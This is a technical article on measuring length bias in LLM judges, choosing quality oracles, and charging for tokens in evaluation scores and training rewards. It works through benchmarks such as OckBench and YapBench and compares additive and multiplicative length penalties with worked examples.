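The benefit of reasoning tokens also varies by task. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models to decide whether solutions were correct, using either 10 tokens or up to 8,192. A program compared the verdicts with an answer key. Of the 13 models, 8 were more accurate with the short limit on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with the long limit on general questions. The long limit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. A token charge fitted to the mathematics results would have discouraged that longer reasoning.

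### Choosing a quality oracle

An oracle's own length bias, like a human rater's, makes the judge's look smaller than it is. If the oracle adds 0.15 points per 100 tokens and the judge adds 0.4, regressing the difference between their scores on length gives a bias of only 0.25 points per 100 tokens.

Expert ratings suit most open-ended tasks, but they are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relied on expert evaluation, describes this difficulty. A second panel would give different numbers, so adding newer models later means bringing back the same experts or repeating the whole study. Having the experts rate some pairs of answers that differ only in padding would show whether they favour length.

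Reference scores from a stronger language model are much cheaper than scores from human raters. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used GPT-5 to provide reference labels at about 0.22 cents each, roughly 16 times the cost of a score from their judge. But a stronger model may share the judge's preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' ratings rose with length, and warns that simply replacing human reference scores with judges' scores makes the measurement circular.

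This can affect part of a test set without being obvious in the results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated to those scores labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

| Quality oracle | Cost | What it covers | Its own length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answer | Almost nothing once there is an answer key | Questions with a definite answer | None, if the program finds the final answer reliably |
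| Software tests | Computing time, plus writing the tests | The behaviour that the tests exercise | None, but they ignore readability |
| Automatic fact-checking | About 7 cents per answer for Zhao and colleagues' checker | Factual claims | Precision tends to favour short answers |
| Expert ratings | High, and hard to repeat | Almost any task | Possible |
| User outcomes, such as whether a problem was solved | Cheap to record but slow to arrive | What users actually do | Possible: time spent reading, for example, rises with length |
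| Stronger model | About 0.2 cents per answer with GPT-5 | Almost any task | Likely enough to need testing |

The choice of quality measure also affects which judge looks best. Laddha and colleagues compared 16 small judges against three kinds of oracle: answer keys, human ratings of summaries, and larger models' scores of conversations. Phi-4 was the most accurate against the answer keys but ranked ninth at matching the larger models' scores. A judge that does well against an answer key therefore needs checking before it grades open-ended answers.

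An imperfect oracle can be good enough if its errors don't depend on length. Zhao and colleagues' fact-checker splits an answer into separate claims, looks them up on Wikipedia and searches Google for those it can't confirm there. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims. But if it missed support more often for the obscure claims that fill long answers, it would make the judge look more biased than it is.

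### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan turn a small oracle sample into corrected scores for a much larger set of answers. For open-ended tasks, they recommend the following procedure:

1. Have every system answer the same prompts, and score all the answers with the cheap judge.
2. Send a random sample of one system's answers to the oracle.
3. Fit a model that predicts the oracle's label from the judge's score and the answer's length.
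4. Apply the fit to every answer and average the predictions for each system.
5. Label a small sample from each new system and test whether the fit still works there.

The fit in step 3 has two stages. A flexible regression first combines score and length into one number. A second regression then converts that number to the oracle's scale, using a curve that never decreases. The second stage also makes the average prediction on the labelled sample equal the average label.

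Length is a predictor in this fit, not a penalty. In the earlier example, if the judge made no random errors, the fit would subtract 0.4 points per 100 tokens. If half the variation among the judge's scores for answers of the same length were noise, the fit would give the score less weight, length would serve partly as a predictor of higher quality, and the deduction would shrink to 0.05. The smaller deduction gives better predictions, but it doesn't estimate the bias. Regressing the judge-minus-oracle difference on length does.

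The procedure's test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The five systems were Llama 3.3 70B, a rerun of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to give poor, confusing answers.

With 5% of one system's answers labelled, about 250 in all, the procedure ranked 99% of system pairs correctly. Labels and judging for all five systems cost \$4.05, compared with \$55 to label every answer. The table shows averages across all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested.

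| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Typical error (0–1 scale) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Fit on judge score | 91.8% | 0.022 | About 95% |
| Fit on judge score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 | About 95% |

Adding length improved the ranking but made the estimated scores slightly less accurate. The ranking task was also fairly easy, since four of the ten possible pairs included the deliberately bad system.

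A more serious problem with raw scores is that their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 runs. An ordinary interval accounts for random variation but not for a judge that is consistently wrong, so collecting more judge scores only narrows it around the wrong number. Landesberg and Narayan compute their intervals by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the model, and they correct for the model's average error on the labelled answers.

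GPT-5 supplied the labels treated as ground truth in this experiment. The 99% measures how well the procedure recovered GPT-5's ranking, and people might rank the systems differently. If GPT-5 favours longer answers, the corrected scores are biased towards them too. Landesberg and Narayan expect practitioners to rely on human raters or user outcomes instead.

The oracle sample also has to represent the answers it will correct. In a separate experiment on pairwise preferences, the first answer won about 51% of the test pairs. When it won only 30% of the labelled pairs, the estimate was off by 0.14.

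### Testing the fit on each new system

A fit based on one system's answers can fail for another, even on the same prompts, because the judge may misjudge the second system's style differently. The test for this uses the residual, which is the oracle's label minus the fit's prediction. If a system's average residual is zero, its corrected average score is unbiased.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system for this test. Three of the four new systems in their experiment passed. The fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the fit greatly overrated its answers. It still ranked last, but the procedure does not report an absolute score for a system that fails. The remedy is to refit with labels from that system or rely on the oracle alone.

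The test also flagged a problem when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. With software tests as the oracle, the average residual was −0.065. Refitting may not solve this, because the judge and the writer may share blind spots.

A pass with few labels is weak evidence, because a bias smaller than the margin of error could go unnoticed. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, that margin is about ±0.06 with 50 labels and ±0.03 with 200.

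Errors can also cancel and leave a zero average. For example, the fit might overrate a system's long answers and underrate its short ones, which would matter a great deal for a token charge. Regressing the residuals on length as well would reveal this. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a broader approach, adjusting a judge's predictions so that they are accurate within many groups of answers, including groups nobody specified in advance.

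Training against a token charge changes how the model writes, which makes it a new system in this sense. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fix cannot be certified with labels on old outputs, so the new system needs a fresh oracle sample.

### Why keep the judge if there is an oracle?

The judge is useful when labels from a trusted oracle are too expensive to collect for every answer. It is unnecessary when the oracle can label them all, as when a mathematics benchmark has an answer key for checking final answers.

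*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple way to combine the two, called prediction-powered inference. It subtracts the judge's average error on the oracle sample from its average verdict on the full set:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average} - \text{average of (judge} - \text{oracle) on the labelled sample}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 5,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 250 labelled answers, it wrongly accepts 10% and wrongly rejects 2%, so its acceptance rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting this error from 70% gives an estimate that 62% of the 5,000 answers should be accepted.

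For accept-or-reject verdicts, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - g^2}{m}$$

where *p* is the judge's acceptance rate on *n* answers, *d* is the share of the *m* labelled answers on which judge and oracle disagree, and *g* is the average error. With *p* = 0.70, *d* = 0.12 and *g* = 0.08, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Using the 250 oracle labels alone would give 3.1 points, and matching 2.2 points that way would take about 475 labels. The judge roughly halves the labelling needed.

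A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If judge and oracle disagreed on 30% of answers with the same average error, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. It is worth calculating the standard error with and without the judge before paying for thousands of judge scores.

### When a token charge is safe without human labels

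Human labels are unnecessary if an automatic check measures everything that matters about an answer. When an automatic check scores a mathematics answer, a token charge trades accuracy against tokens, and the judge's bias doesn't affect the result. But the charge can worsen anything the check doesn't measure. If the explanation matters too but the check covers only the final number, a high enough charge could make the explanation too short to follow without lowering the measured quality.

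When there is no automatic check, the evaluator can sometimes measure the bias with the padded pairs described earlier. Subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels out true quality, as subtracting an oracle label does. Xu and colleagues confirmed with four judges that such pairs make the bias measurable.

The padding in a test of length bias should resemble what models write. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration every time, but marked down obvious filler. A test with only one kind of padding would give a misleading estimate of the model's bias on ordinary answers.

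Rewriting can also change more than length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else. A reward model gave one film review full of typing errors a score of −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. To cancel such side effects, *RATE* rewrites each answer twice, for example making it longer and then shorter again, and compares the two rewrites. The film review's second rewrite also scored −5.6, which showed that the gain came from the corrected spelling.

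Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models of the time and found much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers showed. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their method assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove some. The estimate could therefore still overstate the bias by counting some deserved credit for content as an effect of length.

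Sometimes a rough range for the bias is enough. In the earlier example, the fuller answer scores 1.4 points more than the short one and is 200 tokens longer. After correcting for bias and applying a penalty weight λ, its lead is

$$1.4 - 2(b + \lambda)$$

With λ at 0.1, the fuller answer ranks higher as long as the bias is below 0.6 points per 100 tokens. If tests with several kinds of padding put the bias between 0.3 and 0.5, its exact value doesn't affect the decision.

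If a judge that favours length scores the shorter answer at least as high as the longer one, correcting the bias and charging for tokens can only help the shorter answer. The same doesn't hold for a judge that favours short answers, because the shorter answer's lead may come from the bias.

If the ranking changes across the plausible range of length bias and no automatic check covers the task, the evaluator needs an oracle sample before setting the token charge. A stronger model can supply the labels, but only after it has passed a test for length bias.

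## How to charge for tokens in an evaluation score

An evaluator who has a trusted measure of quality must still decide what to count, how to turn the count into a charge, how large to make the charge, and whether to publish a single score. The simplest quality measure to work with is accuracy, the percentage of questions a system answers correctly according to an answer key or a set of tests.

### What to count

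The right quantity depends on whose cost matters.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens | How much the user has to read | Hidden reasoning |
| Reasoning tokens | How much the model writes before answering | Padding in the answer |
| All output tokens | Everything the model writes | Input tokens, and the higher cost per token of larger models |
| Money | The customer's bill | Waiting time |
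| Time | How long the user waits | The bill |

Money looks like the most practical choice, but the listed price per token is a poor guide to the actual bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with their actual costs on the same tasks. The May 2026 version, which covers 12 tasks, reports that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 32% of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

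The main cause of these reversals is the number of reasoning tokens. The first version of the study, from March, includes a competition mathematics question that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved by a similar method. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much, even though its price per output token was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The May version added agent tasks, in which a model acts repeatedly in an environment. The number of turns in these tasks also differed by up to ten times.

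The 32% depends on which models and settings the researchers chose. Their most extreme reversal, a factor of 28, came from comparing Gemini 3 Flash, which always reasons, with Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) adds that the study used one reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality, so a model that cost more than its listed price suggested may also have been more accurate. *The Price of Thinking* treats each reasoning setting as a separate service, including the default used when the developer doesn't specify one, and evaluators can do the same.

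A score in dollars also needs a date, because prices change while the model stays the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, about a month after announcing the model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that, across five benchmarks, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023.

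Billing rules can also change which agent costs more. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the text they work from with agents that drop it. Dropping it shortens the text, but the provider then has to reprocess whatever followed the deleted part. The paper used the same recorded responses, from 103 pairs of runs that continued from the same point, to calculate costs with and without reuse of the provider's earlier computation. Dropping the reasoning cost more with reuse and less without it.

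Token counts avoid the problem of changing prices, but a token isn't a fixed unit. *The Price of Thought* (2026), which tested language models on stock trading, warns against treating different providers' counts as equivalent and doesn't add them together. For English text, counts probably differ only modestly between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. For *OckBench*, a benchmark that scores accuracy and token use together, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran several tokenisers on one model's complete output and found that the totals differed by at most 10%. That difference is too small to explain a 25-fold gap, but it could decide a close ranking. They tested only mathematics, science and code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text or other languages.

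Token use also varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues sent the same mathematics questions to three models six times each. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. An average token count from a few questions, each run once, is therefore unreliable.

It is safest to record input, visible output and reasoning tokens separately, along with the prices and the date, so that anyone can recalculate the cost under different prices.

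### Forms of token charge

Let *Q* be a system's accuracy in percentage points and *T* its average number of tokens per question.

| Form | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per token | $Q / T$ |
| Linear subtraction | $Q - \lambda T$ |
| Logarithmic subtraction | $Q - \lambda \ln(1 + T/C)$ |
| Multiplier | $Q / (1 + aT/\bar{T})$, where $\bar{T}$ is the mean token use of the systems compared |
| Fixed budget | Percentage of questions answered correctly within *K* tokens |
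| Cost per correct answer | Average cost per question ÷ share of answers that are correct |

Accuracy per token doesn't require choosing a weight, but it rewards guessing. On a test with four options, a system that always replies "A" is right about 25% of the time and uses one token, so it scores 25,000 accuracy points per 1,000 tokens. A system with 80% accuracy that uses 2,000 tokens per answer scores 40.

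Tokens per correct answer is the reciprocal of accuracy per token, so it gives the same ranking. Cost per correct answer in money is more informative, and *The Price of Thinking* describes a measure of this kind called Cost-of-Pass. If the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, this figure is the expected cost of getting a correct one. For example, a system that is right half the time needs two attempts on average. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a system always fails on the same questions, retrying them only adds to the cost. The measure also ignores any harm a wrong answer does, which is unrealistic for medical advice.

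Linear subtraction lowers the score by the same amount for every token. Logarithmic subtraction lowers it less for each extra token as the answer gets longer, so going from 80,000 to 81,000 tokens reduces the score much less than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

A multiplier removes a percentage of the score, so the same token use takes more points from an accurate system than from an inaccurate one. The result also depends on whether the evaluator applies the multiplier to each answer or to the averages. Suppose a system answers one question correctly in 1,000 tokens and another wrongly in 9,000, with *a* = 1 and a mean of 5,000. Applying the multiplier to each answer gives 83.3 points for the correct one and zero for the wrong one, for an average of 41.7. Applying it to the averages gives 50 / 2 = 25. The first method doesn't penalize tokens used on wrong answers, though the customer pays for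 them.

A fixed budget suits tasks with a real limit, such as a maximum waiting time. The evaluator needs the length of every answer, because two systems that both average 2,000 tokens can have very different shares of answers under 3,000. The evaluator should also tell the systems the limit, because otherwise the score partly reflects whether a system's usual length happens to fit.

### One set of results, three winners

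Take three invented systems. A has 80% accuracy at 2,000 tokens, B has 84% at 12,000, and C has 60% at 500.

| Score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 84 | 60 | B |
| Accuracy points per 1,000 tokens | 40 | 7 | 120 | C |
| Tokens per correct answer | 2,500 | 14,286 | 833 | C |
| Linear, 1 point per 1,000 tokens | 78.0 | 72.0 | 59.5 | A |
| Natural log, λ = 10, *C* = 10,000 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 59.5 | A |
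| Multiplier, *a* = 0.5 | 66.3 | 37.5 | 57.0 | A |
| Multiplier, *a* = 2 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 49.7 | C |

The logarithmic scores are

$$80 - 10\ln(1.2) = 78.2, \qquad 84 - 10\ln(2.2) = 76.1, \qquad 60 - 10\ln(1.05) = 59.5$$

For the multiplier, the three systems' mean is 4,833 tokens, so A uses 0.414 times the mean, B 2.483 times and C 0.103 times. At *a* = 0.5 the factors are

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.207} = 0.829, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 1.241} = 0.446, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 0.052} = 0.951$$

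and at *a* = 2 they are 0.547, 0.168 and 0.829. Multiplying the accuracies by these factors gives the scores in the table.

Because the multiplier uses the mean token count, adding a system can also change how the others rank. If a fourth system that uses 50,000 tokens per question joins the comparison, the mean rises to 16,125. At *a* = 2, A then scores 64.1 and C 56.5, so A overtakes C although neither has changed. Replacing the mean with a fixed, published number of tokens prevents this.

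With each form, A wins within a range of weights, B wins below it, and C wins above it. For linear subtraction, the range is 0.4 to 13.3 points per 1,000 tokens. For the multiplier, it is 0.02 to 1.21. For the logarithm, it is 6.6 to about 150, so the usual weight of 10 is close to the lower limit.

### The penalty weight is a value judgement

The right weight depends on what a correct answer is worth, which varies by user, so the three systems' results can't determine it.

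For linear subtraction, the conversion is simple. If a correct answer is worth *V* dollars and 1,000 tokens cost *p* dollars, then the charge in accuracy points per 1,000 tokens is

$$\lambda = \frac{100\,p}{V}$$

Suppose tokens cost \$10 per million for all three systems, or 1 cent per 1,000. For someone who values a correct answer at \$1, λ is 1, as in the table, and A is the best choice. B's four extra correct answers per 100 questions cost \$10 more in tokens, so B is worth using only if a correct answer is worth more than \$2.50. C is the best choice if a correct answer is worth less than 7.5 cents. A company sorting millions of emails might choose C, and an engineer checking a bridge design would choose B.

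The evaluator should therefore publish the weight, the reason for it, and each system's accuracy and token count. Readers who value correct answers differently can then compute their own ranking.

### OckBench

OckBench uses logarithmic subtraction:

$$\text{OckScore} = \text{accuracy} - 10 \ln\left(1 + \frac{T}{10{,}000}\right)$$

*T* is the average number of output tokens, including reasoning. The benchmark has 200 questions, with 100 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 40 in science. An answer key or software tests, rather than a judge, determine whether an answer is correct. Du and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a sample of models got right, then kept the remaining questions on which token use varied most. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but also larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

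Du and colleagues subtract the charge instead of multiplying by a factor because they want correctness to come first, so that a model can't score well merely by being short. They use a logarithm because answers range from about 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, and a linear charge would either barely affect short answers or overwhelm long ones. With their settings, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers the score by nearly one point for a very short answer, about half a point at 10,000 tokens and about a tenth of a point at 90,000. Doubling an answer from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers the score by 5.1 points, and for very long answers the reduction from doubling approaches 6.9 points.

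The argument against multipliers is partly right. In the example above, a moderate multiplier made the 60% system win, while the logarithmic weight would have to be 15 times its usual value to have the same effect. But subtraction doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first. On OckBench's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash (44.5% accuracy, 1,615 tokens) ranks above GLM-5 (59.5%, 45,210 tokens). Qwen3.5-9B (21.5%, 116,222 tokens) scores −3.9, which is lower than the zero a system would get for returning nothing.

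The leaderboard covers 37 models and settings. Here are six of them, with what their output tokens cost at May 2026 prices:

| Model (reasoning setting) | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost of all 200 answers | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 | \$28.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 90.0% | 13,271 | \$79.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 | \$9.5 | 79.2 |
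| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | \$37.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | \$142.9 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 | \$4.7 | 60.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor with nearly the same accuracy, an improvement that an accuracy ranking doesn't show. The order of the top two, both GPT-5.5 settings, is less certain because they are only 0.6 points apart, and one more correct answer out of 200 adds 0.5. With a weight below about 8.7, the xhigh setting would rank first.

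DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and scored 19 points lower, but its answers were about equally accurate and cost half as much. It was the better buy for a customer who pays by the token and doesn't mind waiting.

### The logarithm's base and the scale

The formula in OckBench's main text uses "log" without giving the base, but Du and colleagues specify in an appendix that they use the natural logarithm throughout. The leaderboard score of 82.2 for GPT-5.5 (medium) matches 86.0 − 10 ln(1.4692), while base 10 would give 84.3.

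In a separate table of small models in the same paper, Qwen3-4B-Thinking (22.0% accuracy, 27,238 tokens) scores 16.29, which is the base-10 result. The natural logarithm gives 8.85, so scores from the two tables aren't comparable. Using base 10 has the same effect as lowering the weight from 10 to 4.3, which changes the winner among the three invented systems from A (79.2) to B (80.6).

The scale of 10,000 can also change which model scores higher. With a scale of 100,000 and the same weight, B would beat A by 82.9 to 79.8. Du and colleagues say the scale sets only the level of the scores and doesn't affect the comparison between models. That is nearly true for answers much longer than 10,000 tokens, but many of the leading models write shorter ones.

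Du and colleagues chose the weight partly by checking whether the ranking matched 22 prior expectations, such as that a newer or larger model should beat an older or smaller one from the same family. A weight of 10 satisfied 19 of them. Choosing the weight this way makes the ranking look plausible, but the ranking can't then be used as independent evidence that larger models are more efficient. Du and colleagues don't claim that the weight matches real prices or suits other benchmarks. Weights from 5 to 15 gave similar rankings (rank correlations of 0.88 or more with the published one), but at 25 the correlation fell to 0.66.

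### Charging only for unnecessary text

All the forms so far charge for every token, including those a good answer needs. An alternative is to measure how much longer an answer is than it has to be.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, do this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Some are simple factual questions, some ask for a single line of code, and others are unclear messages such as "help", where the model only needs to ask what the user wants. The researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. The score is the number of extra characters:

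$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of answer} - \text{length of minimal answer})$$

For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "1984 was written by George Orwell." has 34, so its excess is 21 characters. Counting characters instead of tokens avoids differences between tokenisers. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories.

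Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 had the lowest overall excess, at 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. The wrong answer "Aldous Huxley" would get a perfect score because it has 13 characters, the same as the correct answer. Borisov and colleagues argue that almost any current model can answer these prompts correctly, which is probably true of the factual questions. But a check would be easy to add, and without one the score isn't safe to use as a training target or for choosing a model.

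The benchmark counts only the visible answer. Its dollar measure, YapTax, multiplies excess visible tokens by the output price. At \$10 per million tokens, 100 extra tokens per reply cost \$1 per 1,000 replies. A reasoning model that writes 2,000 hidden tokens before a one-word reply has no YapTax, though those hidden tokens cost \$20 per 1,000 replies.

Minimal answers are hard to define outside such simple prompts. If the minimal answer to the question about boiling water in Denver is "95 °C", then even the explanation in the short answer counts as excess.

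*ConCISE* avoids the need for a reference answer. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, ask a language model to shorten an answer in three ways: by paraphrasing it, by keeping only the most relevant sentences, and by deleting unnecessary words. The score is the average share of the original length that remains:

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{paraphrase}}{\text{original}} + \frac{\text{selected sentences}}{\text{original}} + \frac{\text{pruned text}}{\text{original}}\right)$$

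If a 90-word answer shrinks to 20, 25 and 30 words, it scores 0.28. An answer that can't lose any words scores 1. (The paper's wording defines the terms as the number of words removed, which would reverse the scale, but the reported agreement with people fits the version above.)

The score was tested on answers to questions about Wikipedia articles and on versions of those answers that GPT-4o had padded. Depending on the model that did the shortening, the score had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.63 with people's ratings of conciseness, and it agreed with people on which of two answers was more concise 90% to 94% of the time. A language model asked directly which answer was more concise agreed with people only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

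The pairwise test was easy, however, because GPT-4o had been told to make the padded versions notably longer. Counting words would probably have worked about as well. Ghafari and colleagues also note that text that looks removable, such as a legal disclosure in financial advice, may be essential. The score therefore depends partly on which details the language model keeps when it shortens the answer.

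### Verbosity deductions made by a judge

Some evaluations leave the whole decision to a judge. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *DO VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, use a language model to grade solutions to engineering problems in eight stages, from assumptions to the final answer. The same kind of judge then reads the full solution and sets deductions for missing parts and for repetition or filler, which multiply the combined score:

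$$\text{final} = \text{combined score} \times (1 - \text{coverage}) \times (1 - \text{verbosity}) \times 0.9^{\text{sanity failures}}$$

A solution worth 8 out of 10 with a verbosity deduction of 0.1 and no other faults ends up at 7.2.

This kind of multiplier can penalise filler without penalising useful working, which a token count can't do, but only if the judge can distinguish the two. A judge biased towards long answers may give a padded solution a high score and then deduct little for the padding, so the same bias enters twice. A judge biased against long answers may penalise working that the solution needs. The direct question in the *ConCISE* experiment shows how badly a model can distinguish filler from useful working.

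Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between their final scores and those of human graders. That supports the scoring system as a whole, but the verbosity deduction could be wrong without lowering the correlation much. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in padding would test the deduction directly, since it should rise only for the padded version.

### One number or a quality–cost curve

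An evaluator can avoid choosing a weight by plotting accuracy against token count and letting readers decide how to trade one for the other. A system is on the frontier of this plot if no other system is at least as accurate with the same number of tokens or fewer. A, B and C are all on the frontier. A fourth system with 78% accuracy at 5,000 tokens wouldn't be, because A is more accurate and uses fewer tokens, so no penalty weight could make the fourth system the best choice.

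The curve is especially useful for a model with several reasoning settings. OckBench's results for GPT-5.5 show how the benefit of extra tokens shrinks:

| Setting | Accuracy | Average tokens | Points gained per extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | – |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 3.6 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 0.5 |
| Xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | 0.5 |

If the score deducts one accuracy point per 1,000 tokens, medium is the best setting. If it deducts only a quarter of a point, xhigh is best, though its 1.5-point lead over high amounts to three questions. *The Price of Thought* found that higher reasoning settings in its trading tests used more tokens without steadily improving returns after costs, and that DeepSeek's maximum setting did no better than no reasoning.

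Which models are on the frontier depends on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. On OckBench, GPT-5.4 (medium) is on the token frontier and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (max) is far from it, but DeepSeek is on the dollar frontier and GPT-5.4 is not. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, however, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes made them more expensive per question despite their lower price per token.

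Several public comparisons now report cost alongside quality. OckBench lists accuracy, tokens, dollars and its combined score, and plots the frontier. Du and colleagues note that the website Artificial Analysis reports token use and cost. Woolf reproduces OpenAI's published chart of quality against cost per task for GPT-5.6 Luna. The chart uses Luna's price after the 80% cut, and Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price.

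A leaderboard or an automatic system for choosing models may need a ranking, which a curve doesn't produce. The evaluator can publish the combined score next to the curve and state the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. For the three invented systems under linear subtraction, A is best when the weight is between 0.4 and 13.3 points per 1,000 tokens, B is best below that range, and C is best above it.

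## How to charge for tokens during training

A badly designed token charge that would produce a misleading ranking in an evaluation changes the model itself when used in training. If a short wrong answer gets a higher reward than a long correct one, the model learns to give up on hard questions.

Besides additive penalties and multipliers, developers use gated penalties, which subtract an amount for length only from answers judged correct.

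### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, averaging 2,000 tokens, and an automatic check gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0. The additive penalty in this example subtracts 0.8 times the answer's length divided by the group's mean length. The multiplier is the one that Li and colleagues propose under the name Group Relative Reward Rescaling:

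$$\text{adjusted reward} = \text{reward} \times \frac{1}{1 + a\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's mean length, and *a* sets the strength of the charge. The table uses *a* = 0.33, their value for mathematics.

| Answer | Additive reward | Advantage | Multiplied reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.60 | +1.17 | 0.86 | +1.23 |
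| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −0.20 | +0.13 | 0.67 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.08 | +0.29 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, 3,800 tokens | −1.52 | −1.59 | 0 | −0.98 |

The additive penalty ranks the 200-token wrong answer above the 3,000-token correct one. The wrong answer also has a positive advantage, so training makes answers like it more likely. Under the multiplier, both correct answers rank above both wrong ones for any positive *a*.

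When the reward is either 0 or 1, a multiplier is equivalent to a penalty gated on correctness. Taking 14% off the reward for the shorter correct answer subtracts 0.14, and wrong answers stay at 0. The two methods differ only when rewards can fall between 0 and 1.

### Why an additive penalty pays for short wrong answers

In this group, a penalty weight below about 0.71 would put the long correct answer back above the short wrong one. But lowering the weight doesn't solve the problem in general, as a proposition by Li and colleagues helps to show. Let *R* be an answer's original reward and *S* a score that is higher for shorter answers. If training uses *R* + λ*S*, the GRPO advantage is

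$$A = \frac{(R - \mu_R) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S)}{\sigma}$$

where each μ is a group mean and σ is the standard deviation of the adjusted rewards. The length term doesn't contain *R*. An answer that is shorter than average therefore gets the same boost whether it is right or wrong.

Now suppose the model gets the question wrong every time. Every *R* equals the group mean, so the first term is zero, and σ is λ times the standard deviation of *S*. The weight cancels:

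$$A = \frac{S - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

On questions the model can't yet solve, it learns only from length. If all four answers in the example were wrong, the 200-token answer would have an advantage of +1.24 and the 3,800-token answer would have an advantage of −1.24, for any positive λ.

In one group's experiments, additive penalties cut length quickly but lowered the task reward at every weight tried. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* reports a similar finding by Lee and colleagues (2026), that length penalties on wrong answers could make GRPO training collapse. They recommend penalizing length only in correct answers.

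### How a multiplier weights length by reward

For the multiplied reward *RS*, a second proposition splits the difference from the group mean into three parts:

$$RS - \text{mean}(RS) = R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \text{Cov}(R, S)$$

Only the first part depends on the answer's own length, and it is multiplied by *R*. It is zero for a wrong answer with *R* = 0, so all wrong answers in the group have the same advantage. For an answer with partial credit of 0.5, the length signal is half as strong as for a fully correct one. If every answer is wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the group provides no length signal.

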